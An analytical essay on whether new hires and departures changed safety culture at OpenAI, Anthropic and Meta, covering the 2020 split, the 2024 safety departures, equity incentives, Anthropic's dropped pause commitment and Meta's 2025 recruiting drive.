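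Baron and colleagues call their findings suggestive because they couldn't date the changes exactly, so high turnover may have led some firms to change their model. *Organizational identities and the hazard of change* (Hannan, Baron and colleagues, 2006), a later paper on similar firms, argues that changing the founders' model destabilizes a firm more than replacing a founder as chief executive. This is relevant to OpenAI because Altman, one of its founders, has led it through nearly all of its changes.

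### The 2020 split

The later founders of Anthropic left OpenAI at the end of 2020, before ChatGPT and the large intake from Meta. Their disputes with its other leaders dated back at least to 2017, when OpenAI had only about 60 employees. According to Hagey and Jin in To Vima, Brockman suggested in the fall of that year that OpenAI could sell AGI to governments. When Dario Amodei asked which ones, Brockman named the nuclear powers on the United Nations Security Council, which include Russia and China. Amodei thought this was tantamount to treason and considered quitting.

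Other disputes were about management. Dario Amodei agreed to stay in 2018 on the condition that Brockman and Sutskever not be in charge, then learned that Altman had told them they could fire him. In 2020 Altman accused Dario and Daniela Amodei of encouraging colleagues to send the board negative feedback about him, which they denied. Zvi's *OpenAI #16* quotes another account, in which Altman remembered accusing them only of "political behavior".

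In his last weeks at OpenAI, Amodei wrote a memo about two kinds of AI company. He counted OpenAI among the market companies, which try to improve the world by selling useful products. Public-good companies do safety research and address the dangers and opportunities of AGI. He thought the ideal mix was 75 percent public good and 25 percent market. So the tension between caution and products was explicit at OpenAI two years before it had a mass-market product.

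The Amodeis left with nearly a dozen colleagues, but the safety team did not leave as a group. Jacob Hilton, then an OpenAI employee, wrote in *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* that the main alignment team had seven members at the time of the split. Four of them still worked at OpenAI when Hilton wrote, and none worked at Anthropic. A reader replied that this count missed the many people who cared about safety but held engineering and other jobs. Hilton and the reader could both be right, in which case OpenAI kept much of its official alignment team but lost people worried about safety from the groups that built its models, where an objection may have had more effect.

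### The board crisis and the departures of 2024

In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Altman, who returned within days after pressure from investors and employees. Helen Toner, one of the directors who had removed him, later said he had misled the board about safety processes "on multiple occasions". *OpenAI is suffering an exodus of senior talent* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) reports that people with technology and business backgrounds replaced the mostly technical and academic directors who had fired Altman. Fidji Simo, who had run the Facebook app at Meta and was then chief executive of the grocery delivery company Instacart, joined the board in 2024, after the cautious directors had left.

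In May 2024 Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned. They had co-led the superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems far more capable than people. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and OpenAI dissolved the team. In August another founder, John Schulman, moved to Anthropic to concentrate on alignment and return to hands-on technical work. He was confident that OpenAI would thrive without him.

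In *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit that April, estimated that about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had been working on AGI safety remained. He said the departures weren't coordinated and described "people sort of individually giving up". He also said it had become harder to publish research on AGI's risks, and that the communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what was appropriate to publish.

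Losing 14 of 30 people in several months is a lot for OpenAI, where SignalFire's figures imply that about a third of recruits left within two years. The rate for the whole company may have been lower still. In Gizmodo's *A Top Engineer Reveals OpenAI’s Culture of Secrets and Chaos*, Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who worked there from May 2024 to June 2025, says that OpenAI grew from a little over 1,000 people to over 3,000 in that time, and that he ended up in the top 30 percent by tenure. If so, roughly 900 of the original 1,000 were still there, so only about one in ten had left. These are round numbers for a slightly later period, but they support the idea that the safety departures were selective.

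Departures also did more than growth to shrink this group's share of the staff in 2024. Thirty people were about 4 percent of the 770 whom OpenAI employed in late 2023. If all 30 had stayed, they would have been about 3 percent of the roughly 1,000 employed the following May, but the 16 who remained were only 1.6 percent. This calculation depends on Kokotajlo's estimate and leaves out new safety hires. Some people may also have followed Leike and Schulman out or accepted a good offer from a rival.

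Not everyone who left was a long-time employee. Kokotajlo joined in 2022 and stayed about two years, whereas Schulman had been at OpenAI for almost nine. Goldman also reports that prominent researchers such as Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun thought the AGI safety community's fears were exaggerated. If they are right, OpenAI could lose these people without becoming careless about any real danger.

### Fidji Simo and the former Meta staff

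OpenAI was hiring senior people from Meta while its safety researchers were leaving. In 2024 Kevin Weil, a former Meta executive, became chief product officer. Shortly afterwards he wrote a long memo about getting ChatGPT to a billion weekly users, according to an article by The Information quoted in Parekh (2025), in *AI*. Weil also wanted ChatGPT to pass the "toothbrush test", meaning that people would use it every day. Murati and some other executives thought it was a mistake to aim for more users rather than a product good enough to attract them. The test came from Google's Larry Page, so the memo is not a clear case of a Meta habit, and the disagreement was about growth rather than safety.

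In early 2025, after some employees complained about the hiring from Meta, a group of staff circulated a survey on whether OpenAI's culture was becoming too much like Meta's. They later widened it to big technology companies in general, asking employees whether they had worked at one, what was good and bad about the culture there, and whether OpenAI was recreating any of it. The answers would be some of the best evidence on this subject, but nobody seems to have published them.

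Simo became chief executive of applications that year, a job that OpenAI said covered the business and operational teams "responsible for how our research reaches and benefits the world". Сизов (2026), in *Фіджі Сімо залишає посаду №2 в OpenAI*, reports that Weil and the heads of operations and finance began reporting to her, while Altman concentrated on research, computing power and safety. At her first company-wide meeting, two employees told The Information, she acknowledged that she and many others there had worked at Meta. She said she wanted to do things differently at OpenAI and had no interest in repeating her time at Meta, but this did not reassure everyone.

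By October 2025, when former Meta employees made up about a fifth of OpenAI's staff, The Information had spoken to seven current and former employees about the company's direction. Some staff doubted that OpenAI should have launched Sora, its social video app, and worried about the company's ability to moderate comments and messages. Altman replied on the company's Slack that Sora didn't necessarily bring superintelligence closer, but that people would still want lighthearted content in a world with superintelligence. Other employees feared that OpenAI was warming to advertising. Seven interviews are too few to establish how common these concerns were among OpenAI's 3,000 employees.

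Simo no longer runs any part of OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026) reported in April that Simo, by then head of AGI deployment, was taking medical leave. The Next Web's *Fidji Simo steps down from OpenAI’s number two job* reported that in July she gave up her full-time job for a part-time advisory role because her recovery would take longer than expected. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) still described her as an adviser in August. Weil and the marketing chief Kate Rouch, another Meta veteran, have left.

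### What French-Owen and Hitzig described

In July 2025, French-Owen published an account of his year at OpenAI. *Reflections on OpenAI* (Hasnain, 2025) reproduces the passage in which he described a "very significant" pipeline of engineers from Meta. He wrote that OpenAI resembled early Meta, with "a blockbuster consumer app, nascent infra, and a desire to move really quickly". He rated most of the infrastructure engineers from Meta and Instagram highly, and noticed that OpenAI had built its own version of TAO, the system Facebook uses to store connections between people and content.

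The copy of TAO is the clearest example of carry-over behavior in any account of OpenAI. People who had solved a problem one way at Meta apparently solved it the same way again, as we would expect from Dokko and colleagues' research. But TAO is a database, and copying it is not evidence of how long the people who built the copy would wait for a safety test.

French-Owen also wrote that employees could start projects without asking permission, and that his team launched Codex, a coding assistant, in seven weeks. This freedom and speed did not necessarily come from Meta. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes in *Reflections on OpenAI*, French-Owen compares early OpenAI to Los Alamos, where scientists built the first atomic bomb, and says its scientists and tinkerers created their hugely popular app by accident. A small research group with such an app might behave like early Meta no matter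 whom it hires.

French-Owen saw more work on practical risks, such as hate speech, self-harm and biological weapons, than on theoretical ones, such as AI that seeks power. This is roughly what one would expect if people worried about controlling AGI had left and people with experience of consumer products had arrived. OpenAI might have become more careful about harm to users and less careful about losing control of its models. But French-Owen did not claim that either change had happened, and he joined too late to compare 2025 with OpenAI's early years.

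Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI in February 2026, just after it started showing advertisements in ChatGPT. She had spent two years there on research that included safety policies and model pricing. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026), she worried that advertisers could manipulate people using what they tell ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs, though she did not object to advertising itself.

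OpenAI had said that it would label ads and not let them influence answers (Tech Brew, 2026). Hitzig expected the first ads to follow these principles but feared that later ones would not, because the company was building "an economic engine that creates strong incentives to override its own rules". She compared this with Facebook, which once promised users control over their data and a vote on its policies. Her argument would apply even if nobody from Facebook worked at OpenAI, because the incentives could weaken OpenAI's promise among staff who had never worked in advertising.

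Hitzig suggested that OpenAI use profits from some customers to subsidize others, give an outside body real power over how data is used, or place the data in a trust with a legal duty to users. Altman defended ads as a way to offer AI to people who can't afford a subscription. Both were concerned about access, but Hitzig wanted a safeguard that OpenAI couldn't remove on its own.

### OpenAI's response

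OpenAI denies that it has become careless. In 2024 a spokesperson told Goldman that the company was proud of its safety record and considered rigorous debate about risk crucial. After dissolving the superalignment team, OpenAI set up a committee to advise on safety and security, and added Zico Kolter, a professor who works on AI security, to its board. Kokotajlo himself said that some of the remaining researchers had moved to teams where they could do similar work. Asked about the hiring from Meta, a spokesperson told The Information that OpenAI looks for "diverse perspectives".

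Some former Meta employees also took safety jobs. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over the Preparedness team, which deals with catastrophic risks, in July 2024. The newsletter Obsolete reports that he later stepped down to return to hands-on technical work. By October 2025 he was head of recruiting. If hiring shapes a workforce more than departures do, that job may have given him more influence over the company's norms than his safety job did.

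Simo presented her time at Meta as a reason for caution. She told Wired that Meta had done poorly at anticipating the risks its products would create for society, according to *OpenAI’s Fidji Simo says Meta’s team didn’t anticipate risks of AI products* (Paoli, 2025). One of her first projects at OpenAI concerned users' mental health, and she oversaw the introduction of parental controls for teenagers' accounts. But she also said, "Every week new behaviors emerge with features that we launch", and described catching as many problems as possible and then refining the models. Simo does attend to harm, but much of that work happens after release, as it usually does in consumer software.

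More safety leaders left OpenAI in the summer of 2026. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left after joining in 2021, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. Joshua Achiam, who had led work on OpenAI's mission, also left, as did Sandhini Agarwal, a former leader of safety teams, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, who had been at the company for less than a year. OpenAI had put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, who now leads research as well. In a memo obtained by WIRED, chief research officer Mark Chen said one reason was that demands on safety were growing as OpenAI trained models faster and released them more often. Glaese's teams may now learn about new models earlier, but she is also responsible for the pace of research.

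These departures look less concentrated among safety staff than those of 2024. The chief revenue officer and a former chief operating officer left in the same period, and one of Axios' sources described the changes as a long-overdue removal of underperforming leaders. Brockman attributed them to a change in the company's focus. If safety and commercial leaders leave at similar rates, the balance between them may hardly change, although a team can still lose the people who remember its past decisions.

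### Did the strategy bring the hires?

Recruits from Meta can't explain the conflicts of 2017 to 2020. Kokotajlo also said his worries about OpenAI's culture began before the board crisis of 2023. Some Meta veterans had probably arrived by then, but not Weil or Simo. Later arrivals could still have strengthened a shift others had begun.

OpenAI had good reasons to recruit from Meta once ChatGPT succeeded. The Information notes that few people know how to build products on the scale of Facebook or Instagram, and that OpenAI had to grow to justify its half-trillion-dollar valuation. Altman created Simo's job. He also went from publicly calling advertising a "last resort" to calling it distasteful but possible, and he praised Instagram's ads. On this evidence, OpenAI's strategy attracted people who knew how to carry it out.

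The hires could also have influenced the strategy. Weil's memo set a target for users, and Simo told staff that OpenAI was considering how advertising could benefit users. In focus groups, some users already assumed that ChatGPT ranked its answers by sponsorship, and some employees used this to argue for ads. The Information doesn't report whether those employees had come from Meta.

About 16 percent of the Anthropic engineers in Seb's study had worked at Meta, not far below the share among all staff at OpenAI. Yet in February 2026 Anthropic ran a Super Bowl commercial saying that ads were coming to AI, "But not to Claude." Employing many people from Meta evidently isn't enough to make a lab sell ads. Anthropic was also ahead of OpenAI in sales to businesses, so it had less need for ad revenue. This again suggests that a lab's business model matters more than its employees' previous jobs.

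Dated documents could settle part of the question. If OpenAI's revenue plans included advertising and a target of a billion users before it recruited Weil and Simo, the strategy came first. If those ideas appeared only in drafts that Weil and Simo wrote, the hires had more influence. Researchers could also count how often product teams asked for more testing time before and after a manager arrived from Meta, then compare them with similar teams whose new managers came from elsewhere.

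Simo's absence offers another test. She went on leave for health reasons, so a dispute about strategy probably didn't cause it. If she had been pushing OpenAI to release products sooner, its teams should have waited for unfinished tests more often after April 2026, or less often if she had been holding launches back. OpenAI's launch records could show which happened, but Weil's departure, Brockman's wider role and the reorganization of the safety teams all came within a few months, so their effects would be hard to separate from hers. The turn toward coding tools is easier to interpret. Сизов reports that it came after ChatGPT's growth slowed in late 2025 and revenue targets were missed, while Simo and Weil were both still in their jobs.

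## Early safety researchers and later hires at Anthropic

Several former employees told Nolan that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI mainly because they distrusted its leaders on safety. Less than six years later, some people who have left Anthropic are worried about its culture too. But the founders still run Anthropic, so if it has become less cautious, they may have changed their own minds about what caution requires.

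### What Fortune's sources described

The five people who told Nolan that growth had sometimes made Anthropic's careful culture hard to keep are all unnamed. Three are former employees, who may be more critical than people who stayed, and two are "familiar with the company", which could describe an investor, a contractor or a current employee. Blaming growth is also different from blaming the recruits, because a lab of 5,000 can't argue about a launch over lunch as a lab of forty can, however much its newcomers care about safety.

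An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company had tried to start a "race to the top on safety" by showing that a lab can build AI carefully and still succeed commercially. This describes the company's aims but doesn't show whether someone hired in 2026 would treat an unfinished test the way someone hired in 2021 would.

People outside the company were harsher. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who co-founded a group that sets safety benchmarks, told Nolan that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic was the company most likely to get everyone killed. On the day Anthropic went public, more than 100 people protested outside its San Francisco headquarters against using AI to build more powerful AI.

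This hostility could change Anthropic's workforce, because most of its early employees came from the community that now includes many of its critics. If fewer people from that community apply, later cohorts will contain fewer of them even if Anthropic's recruiters haven't lowered their standards. The company's strategy would then be changing who works there, as OpenAI's probably did when it began recruiting from Meta.

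### Mixed motives among the first employees

Ivan Vendrov's memoir *Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (2026) makes the contrast between early believers and later opportunists look less sharp. Vendrov took a junior job at Anthropic in the autumn of 2022, when about forty people worked in its office. He recalls a lunch at which someone said they were all there because they worried about existential risk (threats to humanity's survival). A teammate replied that some of them just thought the technology was cool and wanted to build things with it. After an awkward pause, the first speaker nodded and the conversation moved on.

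Vendrov had expected to help decide how Anthropic would use its models for good, but by November he had found that most of the decisions were already made. The company was pursuing what he considered boring uses, such as automating customer support, to earn revenue that would help it raise money and train bigger models. Commercial pressure was already shaping the work when the company was small enough that half the staff in the office fit on one floor.

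But he also describes a norm against getting rich. The company brought in a sushi chef one evening, and the next day a co-founder wrote on Slack that this set the wrong tone and he would have preferred rice and beans. Before Vendrov joined, a recruiter asked whether he would pledge to donate two-thirds of his equity, adding that all the co-founders had done so. Vendrov said yes, though he wasn't sure whether the job offer depended on it.

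Vendrov wrote most of this from memory, gives only the gist of conversations, and warns that it is one junior employee's experience, weighted toward emotional moments. Even so, the lunch is a useful baseline for judging later hires. If a few of the first forty were there for the technology, finding such people among the next 5,000 doesn't prove that anything has changed without evidence that their share has grown.

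### Doubts about why newer staff join

In August 2026, Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* reported that Dario Amodei had expressed concern about new talent coming to Anthropic for the money rather than the mission. It cited one source familiar with the matter. Three weeks later, a second Axios article also attributed Amodei's doubts to a source familiar with the matter, who may have been the same person. Other outlets then repeated the claim, so it may seem better supported than it is.

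Amodei had said something quite different in public that February. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei spends 40% of his time on culture* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes a podcast in which he said the company had done an extraordinarily good job of ensuring that everyone trusted everyone else's reasons for being there. He may have been more candid in private, since chief executives have an obvious reason to praise their staff in public, or he may have changed his mind as the company roughly doubled in size.

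The Next Web reported that people online immediately responded that Anthropic pays the highest salaries in AI. A company that offers the most money will probably attract people who want it, along with people who would have come anyway. High pay therefore makes it harder for anyone, including Amodei, to tell why recruits came just from their acceptance.

Some evidence suggests that money wasn't decisive for earlier staff. In August 2025, when Meta was reportedly offering $100 million signing bonuses to researchers at rival labs, Amodei said that many Anthropic employees had turned Meta down and that some "wouldn't even talk to Mark Zuckerberg" (Fortune, 2025). But Amodei was describing his own employees' loyalty, and those who refused also kept Anthropic shares that soon became far more valuable, so someone who cared only about money could have made the same choice if they were confident enough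 in the company.

### The interview question about worthless stock

Every candidate at Anthropic has a culture interview with an employee nominated for the task, according to Axios' *Scoop: Anthropic candidates face blunt money question*. One applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if Anthropic someday gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. Others remembered a more general question about safety decisions that would reduce revenue. A former employee said the company suggests questions to interviewers but doesn't fully script them, which could explain the difference.

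The accounts differ on when Anthropic began asking the question. Two former employees told Axios that it had not previously been part of the interview. Posts on Blind, an anonymous workplace forum, indicate that candidates were asked it in 2025. Daniela Amodei said in a video, posted about two years before the article, that Anthropic had held a culture interview "since day one". These accounts could all be true if the interview is as old as the company, the question was added later, and the two former employees left before then or never heard a colleague ask it. Fortune (2026) wrote that Anthropic was "now" asking the question, but if the Blind posts are genuine, the question was at least seven months old by then.

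If Anthropic added the question in the summer of 2026, its leaders had probably noticed a problem with recent recruits and were trying to be more selective. If it dates from early 2025 or earlier, it may have been a routine precaution.

It is also unclear how well the question works as a filter, and it could screen out frank people more reliably than greedy ones. One candidate wrote on Blind that they had honestly answered that they wouldn't be happy, and that the interviewer hadn't seemed to like it. Future candidates can read that post and give a better answer. Some already pay thousands of dollars for coaching or practice interviews with engineers from top AI companies. A candidate gives up nothing by saying in an interview that they could bear to lose everything, whereas the pledge the recruiter requested from Vendrov would have required him to give up two-thirds of his shares.

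Asking recruits to imagine the company shutting itself down may influence those who join, even if their answers don't affect who is hired. They learn before their first day that employees may discuss this possibility, which is a form of socialization.

Amodei continues teaching employees after they join. Every two weeks, he speaks to the company for an hour from a three- or four-page document, on topics ranging from product strategy to geopolitics. He also answers questions on Slack. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026) quotes a Washington Post report that these communications have established "a constellation of beliefs" among the staff. In Harrison and Carroll's simulations, steady teaching from the top allowed a culture to survive rapid hiring. But a leader could also use such teaching to change the norms of thousands of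 employees.

### Cheap shares and expensive shares

Early employees usually received far more shares than later ones, even for grants worth the same when issued. Anthropic's valuation rose from $183 billion, the figure in Kahn's *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, to $965 billion by June 2026. A $1 million grant at the lower valuation gave an employee a stake more than five times as large as the same grant at the higher one.

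People who joined before Anthropic had a product could hardly have counted on this. Dario Amodei told Kahn that at the start "we didn't have any idea about how we would make money". Early recruits with good offers elsewhere were therefore taking a risk, which is a reason to think many of them cared about the mission. A recruit in 2026 could care just as much without taking a comparable risk.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how a delay could affect the two groups. Suppose an early hire and a late hire each received $1 million of shares when they joined, and the share price has since reached $100. The company then postpones a major release for safety reasons, and the price falls 10% to $90.

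| | Early hire | Late hire |
|---|---|---|
| Share price on joining | $2 | $80 |
| Shares received | 500,000 | 12,500 |
| Value before the delay | $50 million | $1.25 million |
| Value after the delay | $45 million | $1.125 million |
| Loss | $5 million | $125,000 |
| Part of the gain since joining that disappears | 10 percent | 50 percent |

The late hire may have more reason to oppose a delay, even though the early hire loses 40 times as many dollars. The early hire still has $45 million, and another $5 million might make little difference to their life. The late hire has lost half the profit from joining, and perhaps the deposit on a house. If the late hire had been granted options to buy shares at $80 instead of the shares themselves, the grant would be worthless for as long as the price stayed below $80.

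How much a fall in share price hurts someone also depends on when they can sell. Shares vest gradually, so a late hire may not be able to sell most of them for years. If the price recovers within six months, that person loses nothing, while an early hire who was about to sell loses a great deal.

If the early hire has promised two-thirds of the shares to charity, the charity bears about $3.3 million of the $5 million loss. Someone indifferent to luxury might mind that more than a personal loss, especially if they think the money would save lives or pay for safety research. Effective altruists could therefore have a financial reason to dislike delays even if they never planned to spend the money on themselves.

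The real sums are larger than in the example. At the offering price of $83 a share, the average employee's stake was worth more than $40 million, and an estimated 598 employees other than the founders held over $100 million each, according to Fore. Anthropic had more employees than that at the end of 2024, so nearly all of the biggest fortunes could belong to staff who joined before then, but there is no public breakdown by joining date. The founders have the most at stake. Amodei's net worth was above $25 billion at the start of December, so a 10 percent fall in the share price could cost him roughly $2.5 billion. He has pledged to give away 80 percent of his wealth, so his personal share of that loss would be about $500 million.

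Delays may not lower the share price. In 2026 Anthropic refused to give the US military unrestricted use of its models and lost government contracts. Its Claude app then reached first place in US app stores, and Axios concluded that the refusal might not have reduced revenue overall. Investors might also welcome a delay that prevented an expensive accident.

Wealth affects departures as well as opinions about delays. On the day of the debut, Palazzolo's *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* raised the possibility that newly rich staff would quit. If the longest-serving employees left first, the lab would lose many of the people who remember the 2022 delay. Huxiu's *末日布道、地下派对和隐身的老板娘* (2026), a very critical article on a Chinese business site, puts Anthropic's voluntary departure rate at only 1 percent. That is hard to reconcile with SignalFire's 2025 finding that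 a fifth of Anthropic's recruits left within two years, unless many of them were dismissed or departures have since slowed sharply.

Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, expects nearly the opposite of dilution. Shultz, who dislikes effective altruism, argues that the IPO made its adherents on Anthropic's staff very rich, and presumably more influential. People with $100 million don't need their salaries, so they can more easily tell a director that a launch should wait, but they can also more easily quit.

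### Dropping the promise to pause

Anthropic's leadership made the clearest known change to the company's written commitments on caution. Its Responsible Scaling Policy ties the safety measures it must take to how capable its models are. In that policy, Anthropic had promised to stop training models beyond a certain level of capability unless it could guarantee that its safety measures were adequate. It dropped this promise in February 2026, and Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that it cited competition and a lack of regulation.

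The change shifted the burden of proof. Under the old promise, the people who wanted to continue had to show that the safeguards were good enough. In a blog post at the end of November, Amodei called a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He said he believed it was possible to build AI safely, but that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Under that approach, someone has to convince the company's leaders that building AI safely is impossible. Amodei was discussing AI development in general, not a rule for a particular model, and Anthropic still has other safety rules. But this is a substantial change by the definition of a caution norm used here, and its most prominent defender was a founder.

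Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to stop alone can be explained without the influence of newcomers. The company delayed Claude in 2022 partly to avoid setting off a race, and that kind of caution always depended on what competitors did. By 2026 the founders could hold the same beliefs as in 2022 and still conclude that the promise no longer made sense. The change is harder to reconcile with the company's 2023 commitment to assume that safety might be nearly unsolvable.

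Other decisions by Anthropic's leaders followed the same reasoning. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the documents for the share sale, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that Anthropic will not slow its development of AI unless the rest of the industry does too. By Mowshowitz's account, the company's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and it tells investors that otherwise it will lose to its rivals. Mowshowitz also thinks the company plays down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. The documents were written for investors, so they may reflect how Anthropic wanted to appear on Wall Street more than how its staff make decisions.

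OpenAI also loosened its commitments, removing explicit bans on military and warfare uses from its policies in 2024 (Goldman, 2026). The two labs had quite different founders and staff but moved in the same direction, which suggests that shared pressures were part of the cause. Amodei has been open about those pressures. Fortune reported that, around the time Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion, he said the company was trying to keep its revenue growing tenfold.

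Defenders of the dilution theory could still argue that the newcomers made the decision easier. Most of Anthropic's staff in February 2026 had joined since the start of 2025. If the same seven founders had proposed to the forty employees of 2022 that the company drop the promise, perhaps ten would have threatened to resign, and the founders might have backed down. Hiring thousands of people also meant the company needed more revenue to meet its payroll. Both suggestions are reasonable, but testing them would require internal drafts and objections from both periods, and none are public.

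Anthropic's cautious decisions in 2026 are also hard to reconcile with the theory. Newcomers greatly outnumbered veterans when the company restricted access to Mythos, its most capable model for cybersecurity work, and refused the military's terms. Whether the newcomers supported these decisions or couldn't prevent them, the leadership's wishes seem to have mattered more than how recently the average employee had joined.

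### Jacob Coxon's four months at Anthropic

Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, in posts on X that more than 100 million people saw overnight. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that can improve itself. The headline of *'Gambling with our lives'* (Huamani, 2026) refers to his three years at the lab, which makes him sound like a veteran alarmed at how newer colleagues had changed it.

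Coxon was one of the newer colleagues. The article explains that the three years covered both companies. He told Axios that he had been at Anthropic for only four months (*Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026), so he must have joined around May 2026, shortly before the company's valuation reached $965 billion. Employees' stock only begins to vest after six months, so he left two months too early to receive any. He still had shares in OpenAI, which might gain from damage to a rival, but he criticized OpenAI just as publicly.

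His case contradicts two assumptions about later hires. He came from a rival lab when a job at Anthropic was likely to make people rich, then gave up the money over safety. But the six-month rule may keep others quiet. A colleague who joined in June and shared his worries would have had a strong reason to wait until December to say so.

Coxon is also one of the few people who have compared the cultures of OpenAI and Anthropic from inside. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not deeply absorbed what was at stake for civilization. At Anthropic, he found that people understood the stakes well but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first. This is nearly the reverse of what one would expect a recruit in mid-2026 to find if thousands of newcomers had diluted the founders' beliefs about risk. But he was describing only the people he knew. He worked in pretraining,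 the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of data, so he may have met few of the sales and finance staff who make up much of the recent intake.

Coxon objected to the founders' strategy of keeping a careful lab at the frontier because others would be worse. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. But he feared that a company under pressure to race would eventually cut corners in overseeing its models, and that paranoia about OpenAI and China could help justify doing so. He had spent only four months there, so he couldn't say whether the company had been more careful in 2022.

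Some of Coxon's colleagues agreed with him publicly. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) names Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, as one of them. Hubinger evidently shared Coxon's belief about the danger but reached a different conclusion about whether to stay.

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, resigned in February 2026. In a letter quoted by Future Humanism, he wrote that employees "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most" and that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. His description of pressure on everyone, including himself, is closer to the commercial explanation than to a complaint about recruits.

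### Staff opinions by joining date

Nobody seems to have published a survey of Anthropic's staff that separates opinions by joining date. Such a survey would need questions about decisions as well as beliefs, since Coxon's account suggests that nearly everyone might agree that AI is dangerous. Researchers could describe a model with one safety test unfinished on launch day and ask each employee whether to delay the launch, for how long, and whether they would say so in a meeting. They would have to compare people in similar jobs, because recent hires include many more sales staff and differences between departments could be mistaken for differences between early and later hires. The survey would also miss everyone who had left, though Anthropic could partly correct for that by checking the notes from old culture interviews, if it kept them.

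The answers could affect the company's governance as well as its habits. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes several kinds of stock. A single share held by the seven founders carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, elects most of the directors and is meant to help keep Anthropic to its public purpose. Employees other than the founders receive a class of stock that has no economic value but lets them vote on a limited set of questions.

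According to Mowshowitz, the founders and employees can overrule the Trust if they act together. The founders would therefore need support from a workforce in which people hired since the end of 2024 outnumber earlier employees by more than four to one. If each employee's vote counts equally, the later hires could decide the matter without any votes from earlier employees. They might help the founders remove an obstacle to a launch or refuse to do so.

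## Hired teams and the existing research lab at Meta

In 2025, a few newcomers took charge of thousands of existing employees at Meta, including those at a research lab founded in 2013. At Anthropic, by contrast, the founders still run the company, even though later hires greatly outnumber the early staff.

### The recruiting campaign

Meta was already having trouble with its model releases before the newcomers came. Fortune (2025) reported that its Llama 4 models had fallen short of expectations, that critics had accused it of publishing misleading benchmark scores for them, and that it had repeatedly delayed the largest version, Behemoth.

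Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, first tried to buy startups, including Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever had founded after leaving OpenAI. When those attempts failed, he recruited individuals. Alexandr Wang joined through the Scale AI deal. Nat Friedman, who had run the software site GitHub, joined after Meta reportedly put billions into his venture capital firm. On June 30, 2025, Zuckerberg named 11 more recruits in a memo to staff. Judging by his descriptions, seven came from OpenAI, two from Google DeepMind, one from Anthropic and one from Sesame, a voice AI startup.

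In his memo, Zuckerberg introduced most of the new hires by the models they had helped build, and wrote that Meta's structure let it move with "vastly greater conviction and boldness". The memo doesn't mention safety, but it was meant to excite employees, so it is weak evidence of how Meta tests its models.

Meta offered some recruits very high pay, but the exact sums are uncertain. Sam Altman said some offers reached $100 million. The Verge's *What's really happening with the hires at Meta Superintelligence Labs* cites reports of packages worth up to $300 million over four years, a figure that Meta disputes. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told staff that only a small group of senior hires had received such large offers, according to The Decoder's *After Meta's recruiting push, OpenAI tries to retain talent*. Some recruits also came with colleagues. Lucas Beyer, Alexander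 Kolesnikov and Xiaohua Zhai all worked at Google DeepMind, then helped set up OpenAI's Zurich office, and then moved to Meta.

Meta's recruiting campaign may have screened out cautious researchers. People in the industry told The Verge that some researchers had refused Meta's offers because they wanted an employer that shared their values, which for some meant AI safety. The Decoder wrote that Anthropic was reportedly not a major target for Meta's recruiters. Both would tend to leave Meta with fewer recruits who put safety first, but nobody has counted the refusals or the reasons for them.

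### A small group above a large one

In May 2025, Meta split most of its AI staff between a products team and AGI Foundations, the group that built the Llama models. Axios' *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google* (2025) reported that FAIR, the research lab Meta launched under Yann LeCun in 2013, stayed separate from both. A month later, Zuckerberg put all three under Wang in a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. In *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta’s entire AI org in a risky, multibillion-dollar bet*, Goldman (2025) warned that Meta's many AI scientists might not welcome a leader who wasn't a computer scientist.

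Wang reorganized the division in August. ETCentric's *Meta Superintelligence Labs Continues to Restructure Groups* describes the four units. That October, Meta cut about 600 of the division's several thousand jobs, and Axios' *Meta slashes jobs in its AI operations* (2025) reports which units lost staff.

| Unit | Leader | Work | Job cuts in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TBD Lab (for "to be determined") | Wang, hired in June | Meta's large language models | None |
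| FAIR | Rob Fergus, with LeCun in charge of long-term research | Research | Yes |
| Products and Applied Research | Friedman, hired in June | AI products | Yes |
| MSL Infra | Aparna Ramani, already a Meta vice president | Computing infrastructure | Yes |

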